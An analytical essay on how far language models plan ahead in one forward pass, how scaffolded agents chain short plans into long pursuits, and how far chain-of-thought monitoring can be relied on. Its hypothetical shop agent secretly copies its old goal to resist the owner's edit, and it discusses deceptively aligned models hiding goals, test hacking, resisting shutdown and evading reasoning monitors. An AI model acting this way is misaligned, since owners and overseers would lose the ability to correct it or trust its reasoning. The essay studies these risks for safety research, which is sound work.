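People routinely pursue aims that are decades away. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated how far ahead people look when they make a single decision. Participants played a version of noughts and crosses on a four-by-nine board, where the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model estimates the value of a position from simple features, such as three pieces in a line with a free square, and explores the most promising continuations. It matched people's choices best when it planned about four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

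Even that estimate may be too high. The researchers note that the model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely, and that they get lower figures if it stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. Earlier studies and the players' own accounts also suggested smaller numbers. Leela's lookahead of up to seven half-moves is therefore not obviously shorter than a person's, though fitting a model to someone's choices does not measure quite the same thing as testing a network's activations.

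Someone who plans five moves ahead in this game may also be paying off a 25-year mortgage. So shallow planning in a single decision is compatible with very distant aims, at least in people. This doesn't show that value functions explain how people pursue those aims, because people also have calendars and financial advisers, and can spend a weekend thinking about a pension.

The same research offers some support for the other side. When 30 people played over five laboratory sessions, their ratings on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by about 90 points. van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players did not get better at judging positions. Users of a mobile app did, but they started out worse at it, so the laboratory players may have had little left to learn about what makes a good position.

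Evidence from brain injuries also suggests that planning depth matters. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to ten patients with damage to a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The patients played worse than healthy people and than patients with damage elsewhere. According to the fitted model, they planned less far ahead and overlooked more of the board. People with this damage often struggle with everyday planning too, such as running a series of errands. The study was small and did not test whether shallow planning causes the everyday trouble, but planning depth probably has some bearing on how well people carry out their aims.

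### Where a distant goal could come from

An agent can pursue a distant goal with little lookahead, but training won't necessarily give it such a goal. A value function learned from rewards normally predicts only the kind of rewards given in training, which fall inside the reward window. In his report on scheming, Carlsmith considers how a model could end up with goals that extend beyond that window.

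Goals may simply not come with time limits. Suppose a developer gives a model five minutes for each maths problem. The natural goal to learn is "solve this problem", which gives the model no reason to disregard whether someone solves it in the sixth minute. Carlsmith suggests that making the model indifferent to what happens after the five minutes would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

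However, training does not directly encourage concern about the sixth minute, and it penalises a model that sacrifices score to act on it. A model might calculate that its best chance of seeing the problem solved is to spend its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to work on it over the next century, but it would get no marks for doing so. Developers could also test for such goals by offering a coin-collecting model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and training against the second choice. Carlsmith thinks this could work well until the model understands that it is in training. After that, a deceptively aligned model might take the coins now to hide its longer-term goal.

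The model may measure time in clicks or tokens rather than days. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks and later works somewhere with long waits between clicks, the same budget could stretch over weeks. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the training episode somewhat more likely.

Longer episodes extend the period over which outcomes affect a model's reward. Carlsmith stresses that rewarding a model for what happens within a month is still very different from making it care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. But he expects longer episodes to make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because a model used to month-long tasks will have more practice in thinking about long-term consequences and know more about them, which it could use in pursuing a longer-term goal. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he cannot justify, that such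 a model is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute tasks.

Short episodes can produce long-term goals too, if whoever grades them thinks about the long term. Suppose a manager scores each of the shop agent's decisions a few minutes later, by how much she expects it to add to profits over three years. She is in effect supplying a value function by hand. A model that learns to predict her scores learns to estimate three-year consequences, even though its episodes last only a few minutes. As Carlsmith puts it, the length of the episode doesn't limit how far into the future training directs the model here, though the manager's ability to judge long-term effects does.

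Her judgements will also be noisier than real results. She might see that a decision will probably make the business successful but miss that it will seriously harm people outside it, so training could instil a goal she did not intend. Or the model might learn only to impress her. Developers already do something similar when they train models to be harmless. Carlsmith points out that a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb that would not go off for ten years, even though the training conversation is over in minutes.

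He is more doubtful that training would lengthen a model's goal as a way of making it better at pleasing its trainers. Training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the score. Extending a model's curiosity slightly further into the future might bring no benefit at all. He gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any tiny change to the man's brain would make him devoted to the far future. But he does not rule this out, because intuitions about what many small changes can achieve are often wrong.

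None of these possibilities requires a model to look many steps ahead within a forward pass. Carlsmith's arguments are mostly conjectures about how training works, as he acknowledges.

### When the situation is new

The main objection to this argument is that a value function is reliable only where training covered the consequences. Suppose that after training ends, someone locks a door 12 steps along the corridor. The one-step agent still rates walking at 0.36, so it turns down the exit, reaches the locked door and gets nothing. An agent that correctly simulated 12 steps would have taken the 0.3. The three-step agent with no value function would have taken it too, but only by luck. In a situation that training did not cover, e may be as large as the rewards, which makes the bound useless. Hamze and colleagues similarly call the behaviour of learned driving policies unpredictable outside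 the situations the policies were trained on.

Similarly, a value function trained on ordinary shopkeeping may help an agent compare suppliers well but be useless for deciding how to respond to an owner who plans to rewrite the agent's instructions in March.

People handle new situations surprisingly well with very little lookahead, though. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. In one experiment, people read the rules and judged who was likely to win before anyone had played. The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of a model that looks one step ahead and rates each move by how much it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. To judge a game, the model plays about six quick games against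 itself. Its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A version that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%.

Anyone who understands a game's rules can construct the model's value function without having played the game. An agent may therefore be able to work out rough values for a new situation from general knowledge, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The games all involved placing pieces on a grid, as in noughts and crosses, and people's judgements tracked the true values only moderately well. Collins and colleagues' model also simulated whole games at the time of judging. Although it looked only one step ahead to choose each move, this is a kind of planning, which a cached policy doesn't do.

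The difference between planning at the moment of acting and relying on what training has stored came up when Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's earlier report on power-seeking AI at the request of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the outside reviewers' comments and Carlsmith's responses. Garfinkel and Carlsmith found that they meant different things by planning.

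Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One uses tree search to try out possible continuations before it moves, and the other plays whatever move its network outputs. He thought only the first clearly plans. A planner can reach a better decision by spending longer on a position, without further training, whereas the network alone gives the same answer however long anyone waits. He accepted that a network might do something like a search in a single pass, but thought it would need a huge number of layers to do much of this.

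Carlsmith had a looser idea of planning in mind, and he named the two ideas after their first names. In "Joe-planning", the system runs something like simulations that help determine what it does. In "Ben-planning", the simulations also leave the system with a better policy. One test for Ben-planning is to give the system the same problem twice and see whether its earlier thinking could help it do better the second time. Carlsmith agreed that Ben-planning is more dangerous, because a system that can improve its own policy without new data is more likely to do something unexpected. But he thought Joe-planning was enough to raise the main worry. A newly trained model that could run better simulations than its predecessors might discover, on some input, that gaining power would help it reach its goal.

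Another participant thought search mattered less than Garfinkel supposed, because a program gets much of the benefit from examining relatively few positions, and developers can train a network to reproduce much of what a search would find with a reasonable increase in its size. In this report's terms, they can turn run-time planning into a cached policy. The lookahead that Jenner and colleagues later found in Leela fits this reply fairly well, and arguably amounts to a little Joe-planning in one pass. But a network trained this way learns the results of search for positions like those in its training, so the objection about unfamiliar situations remains.

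Carlsmith's own position lends the objection some weight, even though he worries about long-term goals. He accepts that an agent could seek power without simulating anything, if training had left it with habits that happened to favour power. But he finds the argument for instrumental convergence most convincing when the agent models the world and notices that power would help. A value function alone could keep an agent working towards December's bank balance, but it probably would not lead the agent to realise, for the first time, that the owner's changes in March are an obstacle. The agent has to run some kind of simulation to realise that. However, nothing in Carlsmith's definition requires the simulation to fit inside one forward pass, and an agent that writes its reasoning down has many passes in which to run it.

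## The case that short plans can be chained into long pursuits

Even if a model can plan only a short way ahead in one forward pass, an agent that writes down its goal and progress can pursue a distant outcome over thousands of passes.

### The loop

The scaffold stores the goal as text, in the agent's instructions or in a file. Each time it calls the model, it supplies this text, the notes from earlier calls and the current state, which for the shop agent includes the bank balance, the stock and any new emails. The model reasons in writing, plans a few actions and carries out one or more of them with its tools. It then records the results and the next sub-goal, and the scaffold calls it again. A single call usually takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes.

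The goal persists in the text passed from one call to the next. The network does not change between calls, and its activations need not be kept.

In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a version of this loop modelled on the controllers that plan a few steps, act and plan again. At every step, their agent rereads the goal, the history and the latest observation, then proposes several actions. A language model predicts what the agent would observe immediately after each one, and an evaluator gives each prediction a penalty from 0 to 100 for poor progress and risk. An action with penalty P gets a weight proportional to exp(−P/10), so penalties of 20, 30 and 60 produce weights of about 72%, 27% and 1%. A model then uses these weights to choose an action, and the agent saves a short lesson from the result.

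The agent never predicts more than one step ahead. Lu and colleagues tested it on household and science tasks in text-based simulations, with up to 30 steps per attempt. Using one of Google's Gemma models, it completed 65.7% of the household tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20.1% for a simpler loop that proposes a single action each time and 32.8% for a method with adjustable lookahead. With a smaller model, the simpler loop did slightly better on the science tasks. Still, an agent can evidently get through many steps by repeatedly making one-step predictions.

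### What writing adds to computation

Written reasoning also lets a model do more work before it acts. A language model has a fixed number of layers, say 100, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, whether in the current pass or in earlier ones. If the model has to answer at once, it can therefore run a chain of dependent calculations only about 100 layers long. Each token it writes first can extend the chain by another 100 layers, because the model reads the token back in at the bottom layer. A model that writes 2,000 tokens before answering can run a chain of up to 200,000 layers.

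Suppose the shop agent has a list of van routes between depots and needs to know whether a crate can get from the port to the shop. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains why a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot answer this directly for lists of every size. To a very close approximation, such a transformer is no more powerful than a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth, a size that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most theorists believe TC⁰ circuits cannot solve the route problem, though nobody has proved it.

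Adding a few layers to the network helps much more than widening it. Each round of work can join pairs of routes already found, so six rounds cover routes of up to 64 links, and the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. Without the added depth, the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

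Chain of thought lets a transformer do more computation in sequence without adding layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains the central result, which the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) summarises: with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T. Roughly, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time and reads it back to compute later gates that depend on it. With no limit on how much they write, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the proofs, in which the written tokens record the machine's state and memory and the transformer carries out each of the machine's steps.

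A few written steps are not enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can handle any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking which of five shelves holds a parcel after a long series of swaps.

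These theorems concern how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they don't imply that a real network must fail to plan ten steps ahead. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Real models store numbers with limited precision and can process only a limited amount of text, so the comparison with a Turing machine is an idealisation.

Experiments support the same conclusion, though. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that writing out steps helped on problems thought to be inherently serial but not on problems within TC⁰. It also cites a 2021 experiment on school maths problems, in which a model with six billion parameters scored 20.6% when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer directly. Some of that gap may arise because worked steps are better training material. It is harder to explain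 an experiment on star-shaped graphs that way, because writing out the route removed the limit on planning depth.

### Two hundred actions, five at a time

Suppose that in March the shop agent decides to open a kiosk at the station before the students return in September. The project will take 200 actions, such as emails, payments and orders. In each call, the model can correctly predict the results of only its next five actions. If it plans five actions, carries them out and then plans the next five, it needs 40 calls to finish the project.

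In the first call, the model reads the goal file ("finish the year with as much money in the bank as possible") and sees $4,000 in the account. It judges that a kiosk would probably pay and lists four stages: get a licence, rent a pitch, fit out the kiosk and launch it. It then plans only the first five actions, ending with an application to the council. Its note might read "Applied for a licence on 4 March, answer due in three weeks. Next, ask the station about rent." The second call starts from that note. In the seventeenth call, the model learns that the council will not allow hot food. It rereads the goal, estimates that cold drinks alone would still cover the rent, and changes the sub-goal. By the fortieth call the kiosk is open, though the model has never planned more than five actions at a time.

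A planner limited to five items per list can also organise the whole project by planning at several levels. One list covers five actions, a list of five such lists covers 25, and four levels cover 625. Chaining still depends on value estimates, because the upper levels are useful only if the planner can judge roughly what a step such as "rent a pitch" will cost and lead to.

If the agent loses the goal file but keeps everything else, it may carry on quite well for a while, because its notes still include opening a kiosk. But when the council restricts the licence, the agent cannot tell whether cold drinks are good enough or the whole project should be dropped. If a customer asks for a discount, it can make an excellent five-action plan to please the customer, but its goal scope has shrunk to whatever the latest sub-goal or email suggests.

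With the goal file restored but the notes gone, the agent can look up its goal on each call but not what it has already done. It may apply for the licence twice, or abandon the station and start planning a delivery service. It can still restock shelves, because it can see an empty shelf without notes. Losing the notes harms long projects most when the agent can't see their progress, as when an application is waiting with the council.

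Without replanning, the agent has to choose all 200 actions in March, though it has worked out the consequences of only the first five. A late delivery can then disrupt every later action that depends on it. If just one event in each block of five actions could go two ways, a plan that covered every outcome would have 2^40 branches, or about 1.1 trillion. Replanning lets the agent deal only with the branch that happens.

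This example assumes that the agent handles each call competently. In practice, mistakes may build up over 40 calls, and the agent may drift from its goal even while the file stays the same.

### Half a second of thought

In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”* (2024), LessWrong contributors habryka and dxu discussed whether language models could do this kind of reasoning at all. They started from an idea in *dxu's shortform*. When a task is long, the possible routes to its end multiply until the end is much easier to describe than an acceptable route. An agent then needs a goal, and a reasoner that can turn the goal into actions, rather than a set of rules about the route. For example, the shop agent's goal file is a single sentence, but rules covering every turn the kiosk project might take would be enormously long.

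Habryka could imagine a transformer searching over a whole written answer but had trouble imagining it doing so within a single forward pass. Most kinds of search are recurrent, meaning that they feed their results back in and continue, and a transformer does little of this in one pass. He also thought that nearly all the training pressure went into predicting the next token.

dxu replied that a brain can also do only a finite amount of computation in about half a second. People still manage long-term, goal-directed reasoning, so their general reasoning ability must come from recurrence rather than from holding everything in mind at once. This is a good reply to the view that a limit on one pass rules out long-term reasoning. The comparison doesn't show that a language model uses its recurrence as well as a person does, and the two went on to disagree about this.

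Habryka largely agreed about the architecture. He thought text and chains of thought were recurrent enough for reasoning about long-term goals, but that training did not encourage models to use them well. A person solving a hard problem learns to repeat the question to themselves to keep it in mind. A model trained to imitate text learns this habit only if people wrote such reminders down, even if the reminders would help it a great deal. The shop agent's goal file supplies the reminder from outside the model.

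To explain the difference, habryka distinguished "1-token reasoners" from "n-token reasoners". Next-token training gives a model no reward for writing a word that is less likely now but would make the next hundred words better. (A commenter pointed out that it does reward the model for internally computing information that later predictions can use, which is compatible with habryka's point about which words the model writes.) He predicted that giving a model more room to think would not make it meaningfully more dangerous unless it was trained on whole answers.

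In response, dxu asked whether a model can combine the operations it has learned over longer stretches than it saw in training. NAND gates, which are simple electronic components, can be strung together to compute any function. AlphaZero learned from searches that examined 800 positions per move, yet it plays better when it can examine many more. So dxu thought it very unlikely that a model would learn reasoning that works for 2,048 tokens and then stops working. habryka answered that he would agree if models had learned 2,048-token reasoning, but he thought they had learned 1-token reasoning.

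Habryka's premise about training is now out of date. Since 2025, developers of leading models have used much more than single-token training: they have done a good deal of reinforcement learning on long chains of thought and multi-step tasks, where the reward depends on how the model used its own earlier output. This is the joint training over many tokens that he said was missing. He had expected that even a few hundred to a thousand examples of it might teach a model to restate its problem, and that feedback on whole answers could make models more dangerous. With the premise updated, his argument supports chaining.

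The update also has limits. Because a single reward at the end of a long task teaches a model little, researchers add rewards for individual steps, as Chen and colleagues report. A model trained this way may learn to keep notes and recover from mistakes without being rewarded for something that happened a month later. The question dxu asked about combining operations is still open here, because a skill learned over hours may not carry over to a year. AlphaZero is encouraging, but board games are much simpler and more predictable than running a shop.

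### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares argues in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an agent built to finish long tasks may thereby have acquired something like desires. The world is large and full of surprises. Nobody can write a complete plan for a programme of biological experiments, for example, because the right next experiment depends on results that don't exist yet, and a surprising result may require rethinking the whole subject. A system that succeeds anyway must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way.

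Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense", by which he makes no claim about feelings or the system's internal workings. A blender does not want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals. On his account, being good at long tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting, so we should expect the two to appear together.

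The shop agent fits this description after the council's decision in the seventeenth call, because it finds a way round the obstacle and continues towards the same year-end balance. Five actions of lookahead are enough, since Soares's definition concerns how reliably a system returns to its target, not how far ahead it looks. His argument therefore gives little reason to hope that short lookahead will produce capable agents without long-range aims.

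He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers chose. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it gave them desires for good meals, warmth and friendship, and humans later invented birth control. A system trained on long tasks might similarly pursue a mix of things that correlated with success in training. It would then apply its skill at removing obstacles to people who tried to switch it off.

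Most of the objections were to the inference that a system that wants things in this sense is dangerous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that language-model agents already adapt to obstacles when asked to achieve X, but that whoever controls the prompt can ask for Y instead. He thought the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and that Soares was switching between two meanings of "want". A participant who broadly sided with Soares answered that a want is still a want if people can see and change it, and that whether they can see it is a separate question.

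Both points seem right, and together they narrow Soares's conclusion. Success on long tasks is evidence that some part of the agent keeps returning to a target, but much weaker evidence that the target is hidden in the model or that the model would defend it.

### Whose goal it is

Another discussion, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from one that can work towards different goals in different contexts. A model of the second kind is enough for the loop. If someone replaced the shop agent's goal file with "close the shop with no debts", the same model could spend its next 200 actions selling stock and ending leases. During either project, the whole agent still has a goal scope of months.

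One participant in the thread on Soares's post compared such a model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. The employee resembles the shop model, which seeks only each morning's approval. The participant thought corporations also showed that a system can achieve long-run goals even when the parts that do the work don't have those goals.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay extended this idea to a system in which one part writes plans for long-term profit and another carries out short-term tasks. The planner learns by imitating human-written plans labeled for quality, so its own objective is only to produce good text now. Another participant objected that this is still a long-term goal, because a plan's success depends on its predicted long-term results. He asked why such a planner would not include taking power from humans in its early plans, if that would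 help.

The commenter answered with the example of a planner that had learned a slightly wrong goal. It wants to make the number in a certain memory address small, rather than to write good plans, because that address held its error score in training. It cares about the number only until the current episode ends, so it has no reason to plant instructions that would help it next year. It writes the expected plans because that keeps the number small. But if the company's success eventually gives it the power to seize its own computers and change the number immediately, it might do so without ever having planned to.

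This example shows that giving the parts short-term goals would remove one danger, patient scheming by the planner, but leave others. The planner could still seize an opportunity. The objector's worry also still applies in a different form, because a plan written to maximise profit may include gathering power even if the planner cares only about writing a good plan. The part that executes the plan would then gather power one short task at a time.

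It makes sense to attribute the long-term goal to the assembled system in such cases. That goal explains why the tasks fit together and what the system will do after a setback, and no single part's goal does. Barak and Edelman offer a useful comparison with cellular automata, though they don't draw this conclusion from it. Each cell stores very little and reacts only to its neighbours, yet enough cells together can simulate any machine.

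Attributing the goal to the whole system doesn't tell us which part someone would have to change to alter it. If the shop's owner edits the file in March and the agent starts closing the shop, the goal was in the file. If the agent keeps building the kiosk because the plan is still in its notes, the owner has to change the notes too. If the agent goes back to maximising the balance even after the owner has changed every piece of text, the goal probably comes from the model itself.

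The agent might also try to prevent the edit. In a call before the change, the model could reason that closing the shop would lower the year-end balance, then copy the old instructions somewhere the owner won't look. That takes one or two actions, well within a lookahead of five. The loop makes such resistance possible, but whether a model would attempt it depends on how it interprets its instructions and what it learned in training about obeying the owner.

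The participant who described the short-sighted employee expected the goals of language-model agents to stay in the prompt and scaffold as long as people engineered the long-range direction there, except in systems that got most of their power from reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved some way towards such systems, so evidence from older agents, whose long-range direction came almost entirely from their prompts, is a less reliable guide to where a current agent's goal is.

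## The case that short lookahead forces long plans into written form

If the shop agent must reread what it wrote earlier to finish a long project, its owner can read the same text. On this view, an agent with short lookahead may still have distant goals, but it can do little to pursue them through hidden plans.

Suppose the agent has to open its kiosk in a town it knows nothing about. What it should do in June depends on the pitch it rents in May, which depends on the licence it gets in April. Working this out takes many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. One forward pass has room for only a few such steps, and a standard transformer can continue the chain only by writing tokens and reading them back. The agent therefore has to work out the plan in text, which people can probably read because the model learned to write from human text.

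In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers must use the chain of thought, which they compare to working memory, for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. They recommend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The paper has roughly forty authors, including Jenner, of the Leela study, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

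Models have shown such signs, writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Developers often grade only the final answer, so a model has little reason to make its reasoning look good. But Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model that needs to think out loud from one that merely tends to. Limited depth implies only the need, and a tendency can disappear with the next round of training.

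Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) offer experimental support in *The Depth Ceiling*. On a route-finding puzzle, the language models they tested planned at most eight steps ahead in a single pass, while models that wrote out their working managed twenty. They attribute the limit to training on final answers alone, which doesn't reward an internal plan that is nearly right, so models rarely discover deep ones. In the main text, they conclude that if similar limits hold for other tasks, people may have to teach such plans explicitly, or models may have to write them out. In an appendix, they say the work "confirms" that writing out reasoning is a fundamental necessity, but results from one kind of puzzle can't establish that.

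### How much fits into one pass

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base the argument on a quantity that people can calculate. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that humans can interpret, such as two written tokens. To measure it, they break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and count operations that can happen at the same time as a single step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

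Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different version, which for a standard transformer comes to roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text, the depth is about 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 and doubling the width adds 400, but doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with written reasoning above 17,000, and they expect ordinary scaling to raise the figure slowly.

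It is unclear whether thousands of steps are enough to plan a kiosk, because each one is something like a single addition and nobody knows how many of them a planning step takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve a standard kind of planning problem. Like the theorems about TC⁰, this result doesn't give a number of steps for a particular network.

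*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the position paper, as saying that experts on circuit complexity told him a limit on depth has to be very low to be of much use. The claim that one pass supplies too few steps for a long plan therefore rests mainly on experimental results, which can change with the next model.

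### Plans that training has already made

A cached policy can serve a distant goal without a written plan. The shop agent might always keep spare cash because training rewarded that habit, and its notes would contain only the balance.

The depth measures deliberately leave this possibility open. Sheffield and colleagues point out that training sends information back through a network in a form other than language, so a naive reading of their definition would give every model an enormous depth. They therefore exclude the training process from the AI system. This is sensible for measuring what a model can work out while it runs, but training may already have done a great deal of unwritten work and stored the result.

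A network's storage is also limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a giant lookup table, with an answer for every possible input, could reproduce any function with relatively little depth, so they limit the size of the circuit to exclude such tables. A real network is also far too small to hold an entry for every turn the kiosk project might take. It has to store general habits from training instead, and these may not fit a new situation. So the argument holds for plans that the agent has to work out for the first time, but not for everything that serves a distant goal.

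Some harmful acts need hardly any planning. For example, an agent with access to the shop's bank account could empty it with one payment. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably do require extended reasoning. But they leave the question open and expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

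### Whether the text can be trusted

Written reasoning may also have little effect on what an agent does. Some experiments suggest that models write out deep lookahead and then choose moves that don't depend on it.

This makes it harder to predict an agent's actions from its notes, but it is a smaller problem for the argument from depth. If a plan needs more serial steps than one pass can supply, later passes must use results that earlier ones wrote down, and deleting those results would spoil the plan. When deep written lookahead makes no difference to a move, the most likely explanation is that the model chose the move in some shallower way. If that is right, the text is a poor guide to the model's reasons, but the model isn't carrying out a deep hidden plan either.

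A bigger problem is that a plan can pass through text that people don't understand. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training starts. Low depth on their measure therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays in the activations.

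Researchers have to test readability separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe evaluations in which a reader sees a model's reasoning and tries to answer questions about it. In one kind, researchers change the prompt in some cases, and the reader has to tell which ones. In another, the model solves a hard problem, and the reader has to identify the steps it used. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models at the time were typically monitorable on tasks where they needed written reasoning, though it does not guarantee that this will last. Two months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

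In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

Pachocki has said that the negative trend does not depend on changes of architecture, and several features of training could contribute to it. Korbak and colleagues expect that more reinforcement learning on final answers may let a model's reasoning drift away from ordinary language, and that training the reasoning to be short or inoffensive may make it a less faithful record. Even when developers grade only the answers, training can change the reasoning too, because the same network writes both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds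 another cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developers wanted. All of these pressures can act without making a forward pass deeper.

### Deeper networks

Developers could also deepen the computation a model does without writing anything down. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its depth grows with the number of loops. A model with a latent chain of thought feeds its activations back in as the next "thought" instead of choosing a word, so its depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of thoughts. If the 100-layer model above had 2,000 such thoughts, its opaque serial depth would rise from 8,600 to about 17 million, and the argument would no longer apply.

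For some designs, opaque serial depth depends on what people count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if the states between revisions are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

Astra has made this a practical concern. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of the model uses looped layers. In response to the reports, Pachocki said that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, notes that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger would also let it do more computation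 before it writes. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, welcomed OpenAI's openness about depth but worried that the number of loops might be low only for now and easy to increase later.

Opaque depth may also depend on more than the number of loops per token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that some looped designs would pass deep unwritten results from one token to the next, so that opaque depth grew with the length of the text. It also reports a test in which OpenAI's models had to answer long chains of simple arithmetic immediately. Astra did about three times as well as the others. The test was informal and unreviewed, and there were signs that Astra was using statistical shortcuts on some versions. OpenAI has not published enough about the design to settle the question. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear,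 but that greater depth could be a significant part of it.

Different training might let models plan further ahead without a change in architecture. Small networks trained on a mix of easy and hard puzzles have learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that unwritten planning becomes more common as models grow, although even their larger models seldom planned far ahead. Short lookahead therefore depends on how developers currently build and train models, and they could lose its benefits by changing those methods.

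### Short steps that add up

An agent makes thousands of calls and can do a little unwritten planning in each. Over the kiosk project's 40 calls, that planning could add up to 200 steps.

But those 200 steps don't form one unwritten chain. Between calls, the agent has to pass on whatever the next part of the plan depends on, so a run of 40 calls has 39 handovers. If it uses notes, summaries or messages to other agents, the results become text at each handover. That is why Sheffield and colleagues give an entire run the same opaque serial depth as a single pass at the greatest text length, provided all these records are in natural language. If the agent stored activations in its memory instead, each call could continue the unwritten work of the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that neither the size of the network nor the length of its text would then limit the depth.

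Even when every handover is readable, an agent can pursue a goal for a long time without writing it down, because a goal stored in the model's weights is available in every call. Suppose the shop model has come to prefer a busy shop to a profitable one. In each call, it needs only a step or two to see that a discount would bring in customers. Its notes record hundreds of discounts, each with a sensible-looking reason. They contain no year-long plan because the agent never had one and only repeated the same short inference. By December, the shop is crowded but nearly out of money.

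This works only when each action helps by itself. Opening the kiosk is different, because paying for a licence in March is pointless unless the agent also rents the pitch and fits it out. An agent that has never learned the value of a licence has to connect it with those later actions, and if that reasoning is too long for one pass, the agent has to write some of it in the notes. Repeated small actions also leave a record, so an owner who compared the discounts over several months might notice the pattern even though no single note explained it.

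### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent has shallow forward passes, keeps its memories in text and writes text that people can understand, it will have difficulty carrying out a new plan with many dependent steps without leaving readable parts of the plan behind. An owner who reads a year of the shop agent's reasoning and finds no trace of an elaborate scheme has some evidence that there wasn't one.

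She has much less evidence about what the agent wants. It might care only about the year-end balance, or it might have another distant goal that it serves through habits and small choices or has not yet had occasion to plan for. Agents with any of these goals could have the same limited lookahead, which affects how they can pursue a goal.

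## How many steps ahead networks look in a single pass

All four views start from the claim that lookahead within one forward pass is short, but they disagree about what follows from it. The claim holds up fairly well for networks with ordinary training, though the limit seems to come mainly from what training leads them to learn.

### Future moves in chess

The Leela network has 15 layers and represents each of the board's 64 squares separately, much as a language model represents each token of a text. Researchers can therefore ask which square holds information about a future move.

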